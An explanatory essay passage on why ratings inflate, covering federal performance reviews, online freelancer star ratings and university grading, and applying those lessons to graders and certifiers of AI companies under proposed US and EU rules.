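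The rules on appeals also encourage inflated ratings. When OPM proposed changes in February 2026, ordinary staff could file a grievance about a rating, and a rating at the lowest level required a review, but an undeserved 5 did not. OPM proposed to end both the grievances and the mandatory reviews, which would make it easier for managers to give low marks, whether honestly or out of spite.

A manager can have good reason to avoid giving a low rating even when it would benefit the agency. Suppose an honest low rating would save the agency $30,000 through better decisions about bonuses and promotions, but would take the manager 80 hours of meetings and paperwork. If an hour of the manager's time is worth $100, the agency would gain $22,000 overall. But the manager would do all the extra work and receive none of the savings.

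Some undeserved high ratings come from easy standards rather than from managers' reluctance to give low ones. Kupor reports that some OPM employees had earned a 5 under their objectives while their organisation missed its own. Some individual objectives had not been reviewed for up to ten years. In one part of OPM, performing a few percentage points better could raise a rating from a 3 to a 4 or a 5. A manager who applied these standards honestly would still have given many top marks. This is closer to the ceiling effect on an easy AI test than to leniency, and it would persist even if managers were more willing to give low ratings.

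Kupor's account shows which rules discourage low marks, but not how much those rules raise ratings. To measure that effect, researchers have to compare raters whose marks have consequences with raters whose marks don't.

### Ratings that count and ratings that don't

Psychologists have run this comparison by telling some raters that their marks will affect pay or promotion, and others that the marks are only for research or for helping employees improve. In 1951, Taylor and Wherry predicted that raters would be more lenient when the marks counted. About half of later studies supported the prediction. In *Where all the Children are Above Average* (1998), Jawahar and Williams combined 22 experiments with a total sample of 57,775.

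They found that marks were about a third of a standard deviation higher when they counted than when they were confidential and used only for research (0.32, after correcting for unreliable measurement). A rise of that size would move an employee with an exactly average research rating ahead of about 63 per cent of people rated that way.

The effect was larger in more realistic conditions:

| | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
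|---|---|---|
| Setting | Workplaces: 0.41 | Laboratories: 0.09 |
| Rater | People rating in organisations: 0.50 | Students: 0.22 |
| Direction | Rating subordinates: 0.40 | Rating superiors: 0.09 |

This pattern supports the idea that raters respond to consequences, because a student in a laboratory doesn't have to face the person afterwards. But several of these averages rest on fewer than ten studies. The results also varied so widely that Jawahar and Williams estimate the true effect likely ranges from −0.46 to 1.11 across situations. In some situations, raters may be no more lenient when their ratings count, or may even be stricter. Jawahar and Williams cite earlier research on managers who sometimes lowered the ratings of employees who did good work, to punish them for being rebellious.

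Even the larger effects are too small to explain the federal executives' ratings. Suppose half of the executives would get one of the top two ratings from a confidential rater, and the underlying scores follow a normal curve. A rise of 0.32 standard deviations would increase the share to 63 per cent, and a rise of 0.50 would increase it to 69 per cent. Scores would have to rise by 1.75 standard deviations for the share to reach 96 per cent. Confidential raters may be generous too, which would account for part of the gap. An experiment also compares two groups of raters at one time, so it doesn't measure any change in what everyone regards as a normal mark.

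It is less clear that ratings become less accurate when they have consequences. Jawahar and Williams describe an analysis in which job interviews had a correlation of 0.47 with later performance ratings collected for research, but only 0.36 with ratings that affected employees' careers. Another analysis, of two intelligence tests, found the opposite, with correlations of 0.57 for research ratings and 0.83 for ratings that affected careers. The 0.83 figure came from only 581 people, so it may be a fluke.

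### Lenient marks can motivate, but compressed ones don't

Bol (2011), in *The Determinants and Performance Effects of Managers' Performance Evaluation Biases*, found that managers were more lenient, and more prone to centrality bias (giving most employees similar marks near the middle), when information about employees was hard to collect and when they had strong relationships with the people they rated. An employer may not mind lenient ratings if they make people work harder.

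Employees later improved less where managers had compressed their ratings, but did better where managers had been lenient. Bol's explanation is that employees who get a generous rating are more likely to feel fairly treated, which motivates them. Compression doesn't motivate the best employees in this way, because they see that their extra work earned them almost the same rating as everyone else.

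Bol's finding doesn't prove that leniency caused the better performance. A manager who gets on well with a team may both rate it generously and help it work better. *Supervisors and performance systems*, a study of one company's ratings, has a similar problem. Some supervisors gave high marks whatever the quality of the team they took over. Working for a supervisor one standard deviation more generous than average raised an employee's chance of a high rating by 32 per cent. The more generous supervisors may have been lenient, or they may have been better managers whose employees earned the marks.

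Leniency also turns into compression when marks reach the top of the scale. Suppose two employees deserve 60 and 80 out of 100. If their manager adds 15 points to each, they get 75 and 95, and the gap is still 20 points. If the manager adds 30, they get 90 and 100, and the gap shrinks to 10. A little leniency may therefore encourage both employees without hiding who did better, but too much gives the better one the same reason to be discouraged as deliberate compression does.

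### Star ratings in an online labour market

Customers usually have less to fear from the people they rate than managers do, but their ratings rise as well. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large website where employers hire people for remote work such as programming, graphic design and data entry, then rate them from one to five stars when the job ends. The average rating rose from 3.74 in early 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016, and the share of jobs with a perfect rating rose from 33 to 85 per cent. Average ratings also rose at four other online marketplaces, including one for renting homes.

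To test whether workers had simply become better, Filippas and colleagues used a second set of ratings. In 2013 the website began asking employers for private feedback, which it promised not to show to the worker or to other employers. About 15 per cent of employers said privately that they would probably or definitely not hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 per cent gave three stars or less in public. Of those who would definitely not hire the worker again, 28 per cent publicly gave four stars or more. Hardly any employers praised a worker privately while criticising them in public.

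From June 2014 to February 2015, private scores fell while public scores for the same jobs rose slightly. This is good evidence of inflation, because better work should have raised both. But the comparison covers only nine months, and most of the rise in public ratings came much earlier.

For the longer period, Filippas and colleagues trained a statistical model on employers' written comments from the earliest months to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later comments. Public ratings rose from 3.96 stars at the start of 2006 to 4.86 ten years later, but the later comments would have earned only 4.25 stars by the early standard. Lower standards therefore account for about two-thirds of the rise. Training the model on comments from a later period reduced that estimate to 57 per cent.

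A simpler check gave a similar result. In the 2019 draft of the study, Filippas and colleagues matched identical sentences from 2008 and 2015 and found that the later ones came with 0.11 more stars on average. Overall ratings had risen by 0.21 stars, so inflation accounted for about half of the increase. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

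All three estimates assume that employers' language stayed constant. If employers came to call work "great" that they would once have called "good", inflation was even larger. Under these estimates, real improvement may explain a third to a half of the rise.

The ratings became less useful for choosing a worker. Differences between workers accounted for about 68 per cent of the variation in scores in 2007, but only 30 per cent by 2016, when the rest was noise. Filippas and colleagues assume in this calculation that workers' true abilities stayed equally spread out. If workers had become more alike, the share could have fallen without the ratings becoming less accurate.

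### Guilt, retaliation and a rising norm

In a survey by the website, 20 per cent of employers said they had felt pressure to leave more positive feedback. Some feared retaliation, and others didn't want to harm the worker. Workers couldn't retaliate with a bad rating, because neither side saw the other's rating before leaving its own, but they could still complain, criticise the employer elsewhere or refuse to help later.

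A change in March 2015 helps separate these two motives. The website began showing each worker's average private score on their profile, and updated it only after five new scores had come in. Workers therefore usually couldn't tell who had given them a low score, but a low score could now lose them work. Private scores began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments hardly changed. The gap between the two grew by about 0.13 points on a ten-point scale and kept widening. If employers had feared only retaliation, they should have stayed as frank as before.

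That effect is small, and guilt may not fully explain it. Filippas and colleagues point out that workers may have started telling employers how much the private scores now mattered. The website also made the change for everyone at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. In the published 2022 version, Filippas and colleagues write only of "likely causes".

Their explanation can be written as an inequality. Suppose that an employer gets a benefit b from being honest, and that a bad mark lowers the worker's future pay by Δw. The employer feels a share c of that loss, through guilt, complaints or lost cooperation, and will give a good mark for bad work if

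b ≤ cΔw.

Managers and customers inflate ratings because they fear doing harm. This fear grows with the influence of the rating, so they find it easier to be honest when nobody will use it. In the credit rating model, by contrast, agencies stayed honest because they feared losing future business.

The size of Δw depends on how other employers rate. Suppose half the workers are good and complete 80 per cent of jobs successfully, while the other half complete 20 per cent. Each success is worth 1, and workers earn the value an employer would expect from them given their last mark. If everyone rates honestly, a worker with a good mark earns 0.68 and one with a bad mark earns 0.32, so Δw is 0.36. Employers with a high c then start giving good marks for bad work as they come across it. Average ratings rise quickly at first and then level off, as they did on the website.

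Filippas and colleagues also suggest that inflation causes more inflation, because as the normal rating rises, any lower rating does more damage and employers become even more reluctant to give one. Four stars was better than average in early 2007, but by 2016 it was far below average and could keep a worker from getting the next job.

But their basic model doesn't produce this spiral. It has only two marks, and when more employers give good marks for bad work, a good mark is worth less, so a worker loses less by not getting one. In the example, Δw would fall from 0.36 to 0.18 if nearly everyone gave good marks.

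An extension of the model comes closer. In it, weak workers sometimes do disastrous work, and employers are more willing to report a disaster than an ordinary failure. Suppose one in ten of a weak worker's jobs is a disaster, and employers always report these. If they also report every ordinary failure, 20 per cent of workers with a bad mark are good workers who had an off day. If employers report only a fifth of ordinary failures, that share falls to 14 per cent, and if they report none, it falls to zero. A bad mark therefore becomes stronger evidence that a worker is weak as ratings rise, though a good mark becomes weaker evidence that a worker is good. The spiral is plausible, but confirming it would require evidence that a four-star rating hurt workers more in 2016 than in 2007.

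By the same reasoning, ratings should inflate less where raters don't care much about the rated party. Few people feel guilty about giving a film two stars, and some reviewers enjoy a reputation for honesty. Filippas and colleagues note that average scores for products and films tend to be lower and more spread out, and in some cases fall over time. They also expect less inflation from institutional raters, such as restaurant hygiene inspectors.

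### Which pressures an AI evaluator faces

An evaluator who publishes grades of AI companies under their own name faces some of the same pressures as a manager. A company will look for mistakes in a low grade and complain, but it won't dispute a grade that is too high. If the evaluator responds by checking low grades more carefully, most of the remaining mistakes will be grades that are too high. A company with a low grade may also stop cooperating, which matters most to evaluators who depend on it for access to unreleased models.

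Evidence about AI companies also takes a lot of work to collect, and Bol's findings suggest that this encourages both leniency and compression. An evaluator who knows little about two companies can avoid an argument by giving them similar grades. A rising norm could especially affect certifiers. Being refused a certificate is not very embarrassing when few companies hold one, but once most competitors have it, a company that is refused may lose customers. The certifier can then expect companies to fight harder over each refusal.

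Other pressures are much weaker for outside evaluators. Outside evaluators don't have to share an office with the people they mark down, keep them motivated or go through a dismissal procedure. They probably feel less guilt about a large AI developer than an employer feels about a freelancer who needs the next job, although a low grade could ruin a start-up with only one product. They may also gain readers and credibility by being strict. The low grades in the AI Safety Index are what we would expect from Filippas and colleagues' argument.

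Employees who rate their own company's models are in a position closer to a federal manager's. If they report a high risk, they may delay a release their colleagues have spent months on, and those colleagues will know who was responsible. Much of the harm from understating a risk may fall on people outside the company. But Anthropic and OpenAI announced higher risk levels in 2026, so these pressures don't always keep companies from reporting them.

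Customers have little reason to be kind to software, so their ratings of AI agents should resemble product reviews more than ratings of freelancers, unless they know and like the person who runs the agent. High scores on the blockchain registry are weak evidence of kindness, since so many seem to come from coordinated accounts.

Keeping individual grades confidential, as the Future of Life Institute does, protects graders from retaliation. But private scores on the labour website rose even though workers couldn't tell who had given them, so anonymity may not be enough when a low grade has serious consequences. Organisations that grade AI companies could measure inflation by asking each grader for a second score that the organisation will never publish or use in a decision. If public grades rise over several years while the second scores for the same companies stay level, the graders have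 probably become more lenient.

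## Why do universities drift toward top grades together?

Universities drift toward top grades together because an instructor or university that grades strictly alone is at a disadvantage. An instructor who grades more strictly than colleagues may lose students to easier courses, and a strict university's graduates enter the job market with worse-looking transcripts. Grades would be more informative if everyone were strict, but no single instructor or university can make that happen.

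### How far grades have risen

At Harvard College, A's made up 24 per cent of all grades in 2005, 40.3 per cent in 2015 and 60.2 per cent in 2025, according to *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (Claybaugh, 2025), a report by the college's dean of undergraduate education. *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), by a Harvard College faculty committee, counts only letter grades and puts the share of A's at about two-thirds, and of A's and A-minuses together at almost 85 per cent. The top grade averages are now so close that eligibility for highest honours depends on the fifth decimal place.

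Grades have risen similarly at other US universities. *Grading in American Colleges and Universities* (Rojstaczer and Healy, 2010) used historical records from more than 80 institutions and found that the grade point average, which counts an A as 4 and a B as 3, had risen by roughly 0.1 per decade since the 1960s. Inside Higher Ed reported that the average went from 2.52 in the 1950s to 3.11 by 2006–07. It rose fast in the 1960s, stopped rising in the 1970s and started again in the 1980s. According to KUNC's *Study* (2011), Rojstaczer and Healy later found that A's made up 43 per cent of letter grades, 28 points more than in 1960, while the share of B's had hardly changed.

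Not all the evidence shows grades rising. Grades at community colleges, which mostly offer two-year courses, seem to have peaked, and Times Higher Education's *Grade inflation continues in US colleges* reports that their share of A's had slipped slightly, to just over 36 per cent. More seriously, *Is the Sky Falling?* (2013) analysed four nationally representative samples and found that grades at four-year colleges generally fell in the decades after 1972. That starting date, just after the steepest rise, explains only some of the disagreement, because Rojstaczer and Healy's records show grades climbing again from the 1980s. Their institutions were not a random sample, but US Department of Education figures also show average GPAs at four-year public and nonprofit colleges rising by more than 16 per cent between 1990 and 2020, according to Fortune's *Harvard admits it was too easy to get A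 grades, vows crackdown* (2026).

### Did students simply get better?

To separate inflation from improvement, researchers compare students who have the same ability by some measure other than grades. Rojstaczer and Healy used scores on the SAT, a university entrance test. Across institutions, they found that average grades roughly followed

GPA = 2.8 + 0.001 × (SAT − 850),

plus 0.1 for private institutions. A university whose students score 100 points higher therefore tends to have a GPA 0.1 higher. By that yardstick, SAT scores would have had to rise by 590 points to account for the increase from 2.52 to 3.11, on a test whose whole range is 1,200 points. Entrance scores didn't rise at all, Rojstaczer and Healy report, and graduates' literacy declined. A relationship between universities at one time needn't hold over decades, but the gap is far too large for that to rescue the claim that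 better students explain the rise.

Another approach is to follow grades at a fixed test score. *Easy A's, Less Pay* (Denning, Nesbit and colleagues, 2026) does this for high schools in Los Angeles. Between 2004 and 2013, the average GPA rose by 0.20, and among students with average scores on a state test it rose by 0.23. But the paper standardises test scores within each year, so a student with an average score in 2013 may have known more than one in 2004. Its better evidence is that GPAs rose by 0.34 among students who scored more than three standard deviations above the mean, whose achievement probably had little room to improve.

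Harvard has no such test. Its handbook reserves the A for "extraordinary distinction", and the faculty committee argues that if students had improved, the standard for an A should have risen with them. By that argument, giving 60 per cent A's breaks the college's rule, but it doesn't show that students' work stayed the same. Students report spending more time on each course outside class, 6.3 hours a week in 2025 compared with 5.55 in 2015. But instructors in reading-heavy subjects told Claybaugh they had cut their reading lists because students struggled with them.

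Claybaugh used the report to ask instructors to review their grading. The share of A's then fell from 60.2 per cent in 2024–25 to 53.4 per cent in the autumn of 2025, according to Fox News, which cited the student newspaper. Students can't have become that much worse in a few months, so many of the A's had depended on how instructors chose to grade.

### Why a strict instructor loses out

A Harvard department with large enrolments gets guaranteed teaching work for its graduate students and perhaps more faculty posts. Many students told Claybaugh's office that they choose courses that seem to guarantee an A. When nearly everyone has an A, a single A-minus stands out, so students take fewer risks as grades rise. About half of the instructors surveyed said they could not give students the grades they had earned. The survey went to people in particular roles, such as those teaching large introductory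 courses, so that share may not hold for the whole faculty.

Student evaluations add to the pressure. Harvard made them compulsory in 2008, and instructors without tenure worry that low scores will end their careers. Harvard's analysis found that grades predict evaluation scores only slightly and that workload doesn't predict them at all. But instructors who believe strict grading will lower their scores will still grade generously, even if they're wrong. They may be less wrong than the analysis suggests, because when almost nobody grades strictly, the data can't show how students would rate someone who did.

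Rojstaczer and Healy also suspect that evaluations have driven the national rise since the 1980s. But Harvard's grades have been rising for over a century, so a change made in 2008 can at most have sped up the rise. Several other causes have little to do with competition. Harvard urged its staff to remember how stressed students were, and many graded more leniently in response, especially during the year of remote teaching. Others replaced final exams with frequent small assignments, which reward effort more than mastery. Some students also dispute their grades. *Grade Inflation under the Threat of Students' Nuisance* (Franz, 2007) shows in a model that the threat of pestering alone can raise grades, and that lenient professors attract more pestering.

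Universities also compete to place their graduates. Private and public institutions graded alike until the 1950s, when graduate and professional schools began to rely on numerical measures of applicants. Private institutions then raised their grades faster. Rojstaczer and Healy estimate that private institutions now give equally talented students grades 0.1 to 0.2 points higher than public ones do. They quote a Dartmouth professor who recalled inflating grades "so that our graduates would have more A's to wave around".

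Harvard's fall to 53.4 per cent came after Claybaugh appealed to all instructors at once, which made strictness less risky for each of them. The fall therefore doesn't refute the idea that being strict alone is too risky. The committee doubted that such appeals work for long, and grades stayed high at Yale, which had circulated data on them. In May 2026 Harvard's faculty voted for a binding cap on A's instead. The committee's chair, quoted in Harvard FAS's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*, described inflation as a problem that "no one faculty member could fix alone".

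### How employers' uncertainty makes generosity pay

A university would have a reason to inflate grades even without rivals, because employers can't tell whether its high grades come from generous grading or a strong cohort (Chan, Li and Suen, 2007, *A Signaling Theory of Grade Inflation*).

A hypothetical university has 100 students, of whom 60 are able in a strong year and 30 in a weak year. Both kinds of year are equally likely, and only the university knows which it is having. Employers would pay $80,000 for an able graduate and $50,000 for an ordinary one, but they see only each graduate's grade and how many A's the university gave. The university gives either 60 A's or 30. It inflates grades if it gives 60 in a weak year, because 30 ordinary students then get A's along with the 30 able ones.

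The university wants all its graduates to be paid well, but it gives five times as much weight to a dollar earned by an able one, perhaps because able graduates make better-known alumni and larger donors. In a weak year it compares what inflation costs its able students with what its ordinary students gain. The answer depends on how often employers think it inflates:

| Share of weak years with inflated grades | Pay for an A when there are 60 | Loss to 30 able students, times five | Gain to 30 ordinary students |
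|---|---|---|---|
| None | $80,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Half | $75,000 | $750,000 | $750,000 |
| All | $72,500 | $1,125,000 | $675,000 |

If employers trusted the grades completely, inflating would cost able students nothing, so the university would inflate. If it inflated every weak year, employers would discount its A's so heavily that honesty would be the better choice. The two sides balance when it inflates in half of weak years. In general, that share is

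[π / (1 − π)] × (φ_F / φ_U) × 1 / (R − 1),

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here π is the chance of a strong year, φ_F and φ_U are the shares of able students in strong and weak years, and R is the extra weight on able students. In the example it is 1 × 2 × ¼, or one-half. If strong cohorts came two years in three, the university would inflate in every weak year, because employers would find 60 A's easier to believe. This may be why elite universities have a reputation for easy grading.

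Employers in the model aren't fooled on average, and the university ends up worse off. In strong years its 60 able graduates earn $75,000 each instead of $80,000. In weak years the benefit to ordinary students only offsets the harm to able ones. The university would do better if it could promise to grade honestly, but employers can't check the promise.

### Why one university's generosity invites another's

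Now add a second, identical university whose cohort is as strong or as weak as the first's in four years out of five. If the second university grades honestly, employers can check the first's grades against it. Suppose the first still inflated grades in half of its weak years. Employers who saw 60 A's at the first university and 30 at the second would put the chance that the first had a strong cohort at one in three, and would pay $70,000 for an A instead of $75,000. Knowing this, the first university would inflate in only about 17 per cent of weak years.

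But if the second university gives 60 A's every year, its grades reveal nothing about the cohort. They can't expose inflation at the first university, which goes back to inflating in half of weak years. In the model of Chan and colleagues, easy grading spreads this way because the quality of one university's students is evidence about the quality of the other's. Without that link, neither university would respond to the other's grading.

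When the two universities in the example adjust to each other, each inflates grades in about 23 per cent of weak years, less than half as often as a university with no neighbour. Comparison therefore restrains inflation even though it helps inflation spread, and Chan and colleagues find that adding more universities usually restrains it further. If one university becomes more generous for some outside reason, the other follows, the first responds, and grades rise in steps that look like a trend. Chan and colleagues acknowledge, however, that their model explains why grades are too high better than why they have kept rising.

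*An Economic Theory of Grade Inflation* (Yang and Yip, 2003) offers a different explanation. A university that gives good grades to weak students lowers the average quality of everyone with good grades, but it ignores this effect. Part of the harm falls on other universities' graduates, so each university inflates grades too much, much as fishers overfish a shared stock. The two theories differ on whether a university benefits from being strict. If employers judge each university by its own record, one that becomes convincingly strict makes its A's worth more. It gets little credit if employers treat all A's alike, and its students suffer.

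The evidence is mixed on whether evaluators adjust enough for differences in grading. Admissions deans at law and medical schools told Harvard that they already adjust, and would still take its students under a grading cap. Rojstaczer and Healy think evaluators adjust too little, and that generous grading helps explain why private universities place so many students in top professional schools. But the deans have a reason to present their own judgment as sound, and the private universities' success could also reflect prestige or wealth.

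### What inflated grades cost

One law school dean told Harvard that grades are "almost useless". Admissions committees say they rely more than they would like on entrance tests, and Claybaugh found that some prize committees use confidential letters to tell apart students with identical averages. Harvard's committee warns that employers turn to informal networks, which favour students with connections. Nationally, the share of employers that screen applicants by GPA fell from 73 per cent before the pandemic to 42 per cent, though employers may have had reasons other than grade inflation, such as better skills tests.

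Lenient grading may also reduce learning. The most detailed evidence comes from Denning and colleagues, who studied high school teachers in Los Angeles and Maryland. They measured each teacher's leniency by asking how much higher a student's grade was than the student's record would predict:

grade = a × (this year's test score) + b × (last year's grade) + other controls + teacher's leniency + error.

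The controls include earlier test scores, absences and suspensions. The researchers estimated each teacher's leniency from that teacher's other years, so that they would not mistake one unusually good class for leniency. They then compared the outcomes of students with more and less lenient teachers, allowing for how much each teacher improved test scores and behaviour.

In Los Angeles, a year with maths and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered students' test scores the next year by about 0.02 standard deviations and their chance of graduating from high school by 0.8 percentage points. In Maryland, the effect on graduation was only 0.1 points, but enrolment in further education the following year fell by 0.6 points. The researchers could also follow Maryland students into work, and found that annual earnings were $56 to $145 lower over the first six years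 after students were due to finish school.

Those losses are small per student, but a teacher has about 92 students a year. Denning and colleagues estimate that one such teacher reduces the combined lifetime earnings of a year's students by $213,872, or about $2,300 each. This figure assumes that the percentage loss seen in the first six years lasts for a whole career, so the estimates of yearly losses are more reliable.

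Leniency at the pass mark had different effects from easy A's, which mainly give students less reason to study. Teachers who were more inclined to turn an F into a D reduced the share of students who had to repeat a year by 1.2 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.4 in Maryland. They also raised graduation rates slightly, because an undeserved pass keeps a struggling student in school, and they did no measurable harm to later test scores. Their students earned a little more for the first three years, though fewer of them completed a bachelor's degree.

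Schools didn't assign students to teachers at random, so lenient teachers might have had students who were already heading for worse results. Denning and colleagues checked for this using information they had left out of the calculation, such as grades from two years earlier, and found almost no sign of it. They also cite a study of the US Naval Academy, which does assign students to instructors at random. Students there whose instructors gave higher grades tended to do worse in follow-on courses, so the harm isn't confined to high schools. But these studies compare lenient teachers with strict ones at the same time, so they don't measure what happens when everyone's grades rise together.

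The economists Boleslavsky and Cotton argue in VoxEU that universities have more reason to invest in teaching when they are free to inflate grades, and that the improvement can benefit employers even though grades become less informative. Their result is theoretical, and Denning and colleagues' evidence on learning suggests the opposite, at least for individual teachers.

### Rival certifiers and national AI safety labels

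Buyers of certified AI systems are in much the same position as employers, because a high pass rate can mean either a lenient certifier or careful applicants. Leniency could also spread between certifiers, because the systems they assess are likely to improve or get worse together, especially if many are built on the same few models. If one country's AI safety label were given to almost every product, a high pass rate for another country's label would look less suspicious. A strict label could make lenient ones easier to spot, but only if certifiers publish how many applicants they refuse. If governments agreed to treat all their labels as equivalent, a certifier would get little credit for being strict, as in Yang and Yip's theory.

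Certifiers may also have less reason than universities to avoid inflating ratings. The university in the example weights able students five times as heavily as ordinary ones. If it weighted them only three times as heavily, it would inflate grades in every weak year. A certifier that values all its clients about equally has even less reason to protect the best of them.

The comparison is weaker where buyers can test a product themselves. A company choosing a customer service system can try it on thousands of its own past queries before paying, but testing a graduate this way is much harder. Chan and colleagues model this kind of checking as a cost to the university for each undeserved A that employers detect. In the example, an expected cost of $15,000 per undeserved A would reduce inflation from half of weak years to one in five, and $30,000 would end it. Chan and colleagues suggest this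 explains why physics departments, whose graduates' skills are easier to examine, grade more strictly than sociology departments. Rojstaczer and Healy's data fit that idea, with science departments grading about 0.4 points below the humanities.

But buyers can't test for qualities that only insiders can see, such as how carefully the developer checked the model before release, and small buyers may not test at all. Labels are therefore most likely to stay accurate for qualities that large buyers check themselves, and to inflate where buyers have no other evidence.

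## Who will choose and pay the certifiers of AI systems?

AI developers will mostly choose their own certifiers and will usually pay them. Issuers of mortgage securities also chose and paid the credit rating agencies when ratings of those securities became inflated. Lawmakers have tried to limit the damage, for example by banning fees that depend on the result. But under nearly every law and bill so far, the company that needs the certificate still picks the certifier.

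### Laws and bills as of December 2026

The most detailed plan is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. It would require developers of the most advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year if they had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. The auditor would check whether the developer follows its own safety policy.

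Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain a licensed certifier, which would judge whether the policy is good enough. At least every six months, the certifier would report on whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk enough for its models' expected benefits to outweigh the remaining risk. Under the bill, a risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage.

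The auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result, and neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The July text has no such rule for certifiers and leaves open who pays them. A new official in the Commerce Department would license the certifiers and write rules on conflicts of interest.

The House sent the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It has not become law, and Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), published in the newsletter Transformer in December, counts it as one of three serious bills on frontier AI. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own audit rules on frontier developers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), but none of the three bills now overrides stronger state laws. Developers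 may have to choose auditors before Congress acts, because the SI Force, a White House body, has given them until 31 December to hire some.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September, does not require any company to hire a certifier, according to the final text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A state agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria for designating certifiers. Certifiers may accept payment from the companies they assess "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that depend on the result. A companion law, AB 1405, requires a state registry of AI auditors by January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from doing the audits it covers. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, warned that they would add to a patchwork of rules.

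SB 813 also requires each certifier to report every year on its methods and on any funding changes that affect its independence. The reports don't have to include how many companies passed or failed, so Californians won't be able to work out a certifier's pass rate from them.

Connecticut has gone further than California in rewarding certification, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026). A law passed in the spring lets the state's consumer protection department approve up to five certifiers in a pilot program. Their certificates will help companies in court but won't fully shield them. Illinois requires frontier developers to get an independent audit every year, and Virginia has asked a commission to recommend how to license auditors, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party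 audits*.

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since 2024, most developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assess their own compliance. Outside checks are mainly for products that already needed them, such as many medical devices, and for some biometric systems. National authorities designate the organisations that do these checks, called notified bodies, and the developer picks one and pays its fee. The main exception is that if a biometric system to be used by police, immigration or asylum authorities needs an outside check, a public authority does it and the developer cannot choose the certifier.

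The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. A voluntary code of practice from 2025 commits companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, except in some cases, such as when a company has searched for evaluators and found none. The company appoints the evaluators. Following the code helps a company show that it complies with the Act, but doesn't earn it a certificate.

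| | Who picks the certifier? | Who pays? | Who licenses it? | What does a pass earn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The developer | Left open | US Commerce Department | No direct reward, but a bad report can lead to an emergency order |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants one | Usually the developer | A state agency | A court may take the audit into account |
| Connecticut's pilot | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | State consumer protection department | Help in court, short of full protection |
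| EU AI Act, outside checks | Usually the developer | The developer | National authorities | The right to sell the system throughout the EU |

### The case for competing private certifiers

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls her version of this idea "regulatory markets". A government decides what level of safety it wants, licenses private regulators to achieve it, and requires every developer to buy oversight from one of them. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system, which he calls "private governance" and compares to bank supervision. A nonprofit called Fathom turned Ball's version into model legislation and backed SB 813.

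Supporters of private certification argue that officials understand AI systems less well than the companies that build them, and that rules fixed in advance soon go out of date. They say private certifiers would be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods. Andrew Freedman, the chief executive of Fathom, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes". Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing certifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law.

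The threat of losing a licence is supposed to keep certifiers strict. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a certifier would have to submit a plan of its tests and methods and explain how it will keep them up to date. The Commerce Department would have to revoke a certifier's licence if its methods became obsolete, if it lost its independence from the AI industry, or if the models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. In the last case, the certifier could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the developer was to blame for not carrying it out.

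This defence discourages leniency by giving certifiers a reason to report every doubt. But if every certifier protected itself by listing thirty weaknesses at every company, readers would struggle to tell a dangerous developer from a careful one.

The threat also works only if someone is likely to discover a lenient assessment. Suppose that a certifier's licence is worth $200 million in future profits, and that a client worth $5 million will leave unless it gets a favourable report. If a lenient report has a 2 per cent chance of costing the certifier its licence, the expected loss is $4 million, so leniency is profitable. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $20 million, which is more than the client is worth. Catastrophes are rare, so waiting for one would expose very few bad assessments. The bill would let the Commerce Department order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" the findings,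 which could raise the chance of discovery considerably.

The fear of losing their reputation may also help keep certifiers honest, though it didn't stop the accounting firm Arthur Andersen from approving Enron's books. The Transparency Coalition, which supports third-party audits, points out that a single fraud can destroy an auditor, as happened to Andersen afterward.

### Would developers pick lenient certifiers?

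Weil objects that competition among certifiers, which is supposed to improve them, will make them more lenient. A certifier needs repeat business from the companies it assesses, and a company looking for a lenient certifier will find one. He compares this to the rating shopping that helped inflate credit ratings before 2008.

The FRONTIER Act's ban on paying auditors by result would not remove this pressure, even if the Commerce Department extended it to certifiers. A certifier could still lose next year's contract over a bad report, even if its fee were the same either way. Having few clients would add to the pressure, and few companies are likely to spend $10 billion on AI in three years. If six companies had to hire a certifier and four certifiers split the work equally, a certifier that lost one client would lose two-thirds of this business.

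But the bill would stop AI developers from shopping for a favorable assessment by hiding completed ones they dislike. A certifier would have to send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, and the developer would have to publish a redacted copy within 30 days. Arrangers of mortgage securities could drop an agency whose rating they disliked and keep the rating secret. A developer could still ask several certifiers about their methods before hiring one, or replace a strict one later. SB 813, by contrast, doesn't require anyone to publish the audits or send them to the state.

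Weil also argues that protecting certified companies from lawsuits makes matters worse. Suppose a developer can spend $10 million on a safeguard that would reduce the damages it expects to pay by $15 million. It has good reason to buy the safeguard. But if a certificate protects it from 80 per cent of those damages, the safeguard saves it only $3 million, so it will buy the safeguard only if the certifier requires it. The developer then has more reason to look for a certifier with few requirements.

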